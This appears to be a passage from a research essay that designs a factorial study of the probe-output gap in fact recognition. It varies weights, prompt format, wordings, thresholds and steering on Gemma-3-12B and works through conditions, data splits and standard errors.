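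*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) divides a performance gap in recursive language models into four components. It measures three of them by comparing pairs of conditions that differ in only one respect. The fourth, calibration, overlaps with the others, so the paper reports it separately and leaves it out of the sum. Studies of the probe-generation gap could sensibly treat a fitted threshold the same way. However, the paper measures the three components in only one order, so its results don't show how their shares would change in a different order.

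### A study that could do it

One model family and a few thousand facts would be enough for a first attempt. Gemma-3-12B would be a good choice, because Khalil and Mourad found that its chat version recalled far fewer facts than its base version. The study would cross five factors:

| Factor | Starting condition | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chat | Base |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Text to complete |
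| Wordings | One | Average over ten |
| Threshold | Zero | Fitted |
| Steering | None | Fixed push towards "true" |

For each fact, the model would judge two proposed answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong, by answering YES or NO to each. Every condition would use the same two answers. Fitting a threshold requires a yes-or-no task, so the study would measure how well models recognise facts rather than recall them.

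The five factors give 2⁵ = 32 conditions. A control that steers along a random direction of the same size adds 16, for 48 in total. Most of these need no extra computation, because researchers can fit thresholds and average wordings from margins they have already saved. Only the weights, the format and the three kinds of steering require separate runs, which makes 12 set-ups. With ten wordings, two candidates and 2,000 test facts, that comes to 480,000 short runs.

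The researchers would train the probes, fit the thresholds and compute the steering directions on one set of facts, choose layers and steering strengths on a second, and report results on the 2,000 test facts. They would keep all wordings of a fact in the same set. They should steer well before the last layer so that steering doesn't duplicate the threshold repair.

Each combination of weights and format needs its own probe, trained without steering and scored on the same wordings as the output. The study should report the probe's score, the output's score and the gap between them. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers should repeatedly resample the facts and use each resample for every condition, as *Beyond Depth Truncation* does, because results on the same facts are strongly correlated across conditions.

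An accuracy near 50% on 2,000 independent judgements has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. An interaction compares four accuracies, so its standard error would be about 2.2 points if they were independent. Using the same facts in every condition would probably make it smaller. An interaction of 6 points would therefore be detectable. Three-way and higher interactions would be harder to measure, and results for separate types of fact would need more data.

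The study's weakest assumption is that each change repairs one fault and nothing else. Base weights differ from chat weights in everything that post-training changed. Averaging over wordings removes noise as well as the effect of a bad prompt, and steering adds information from the labels used to find the direction. No change specifically targets late override, and adding one would double the number of conditions. The shares would therefore describe the causes only indirectly, through the repairs. Running the same analysis on models with planted faults would test how serious this problem is. If a model's only fault is a constant added to its YES logit, the fitted threshold should get nearly all of the credit.
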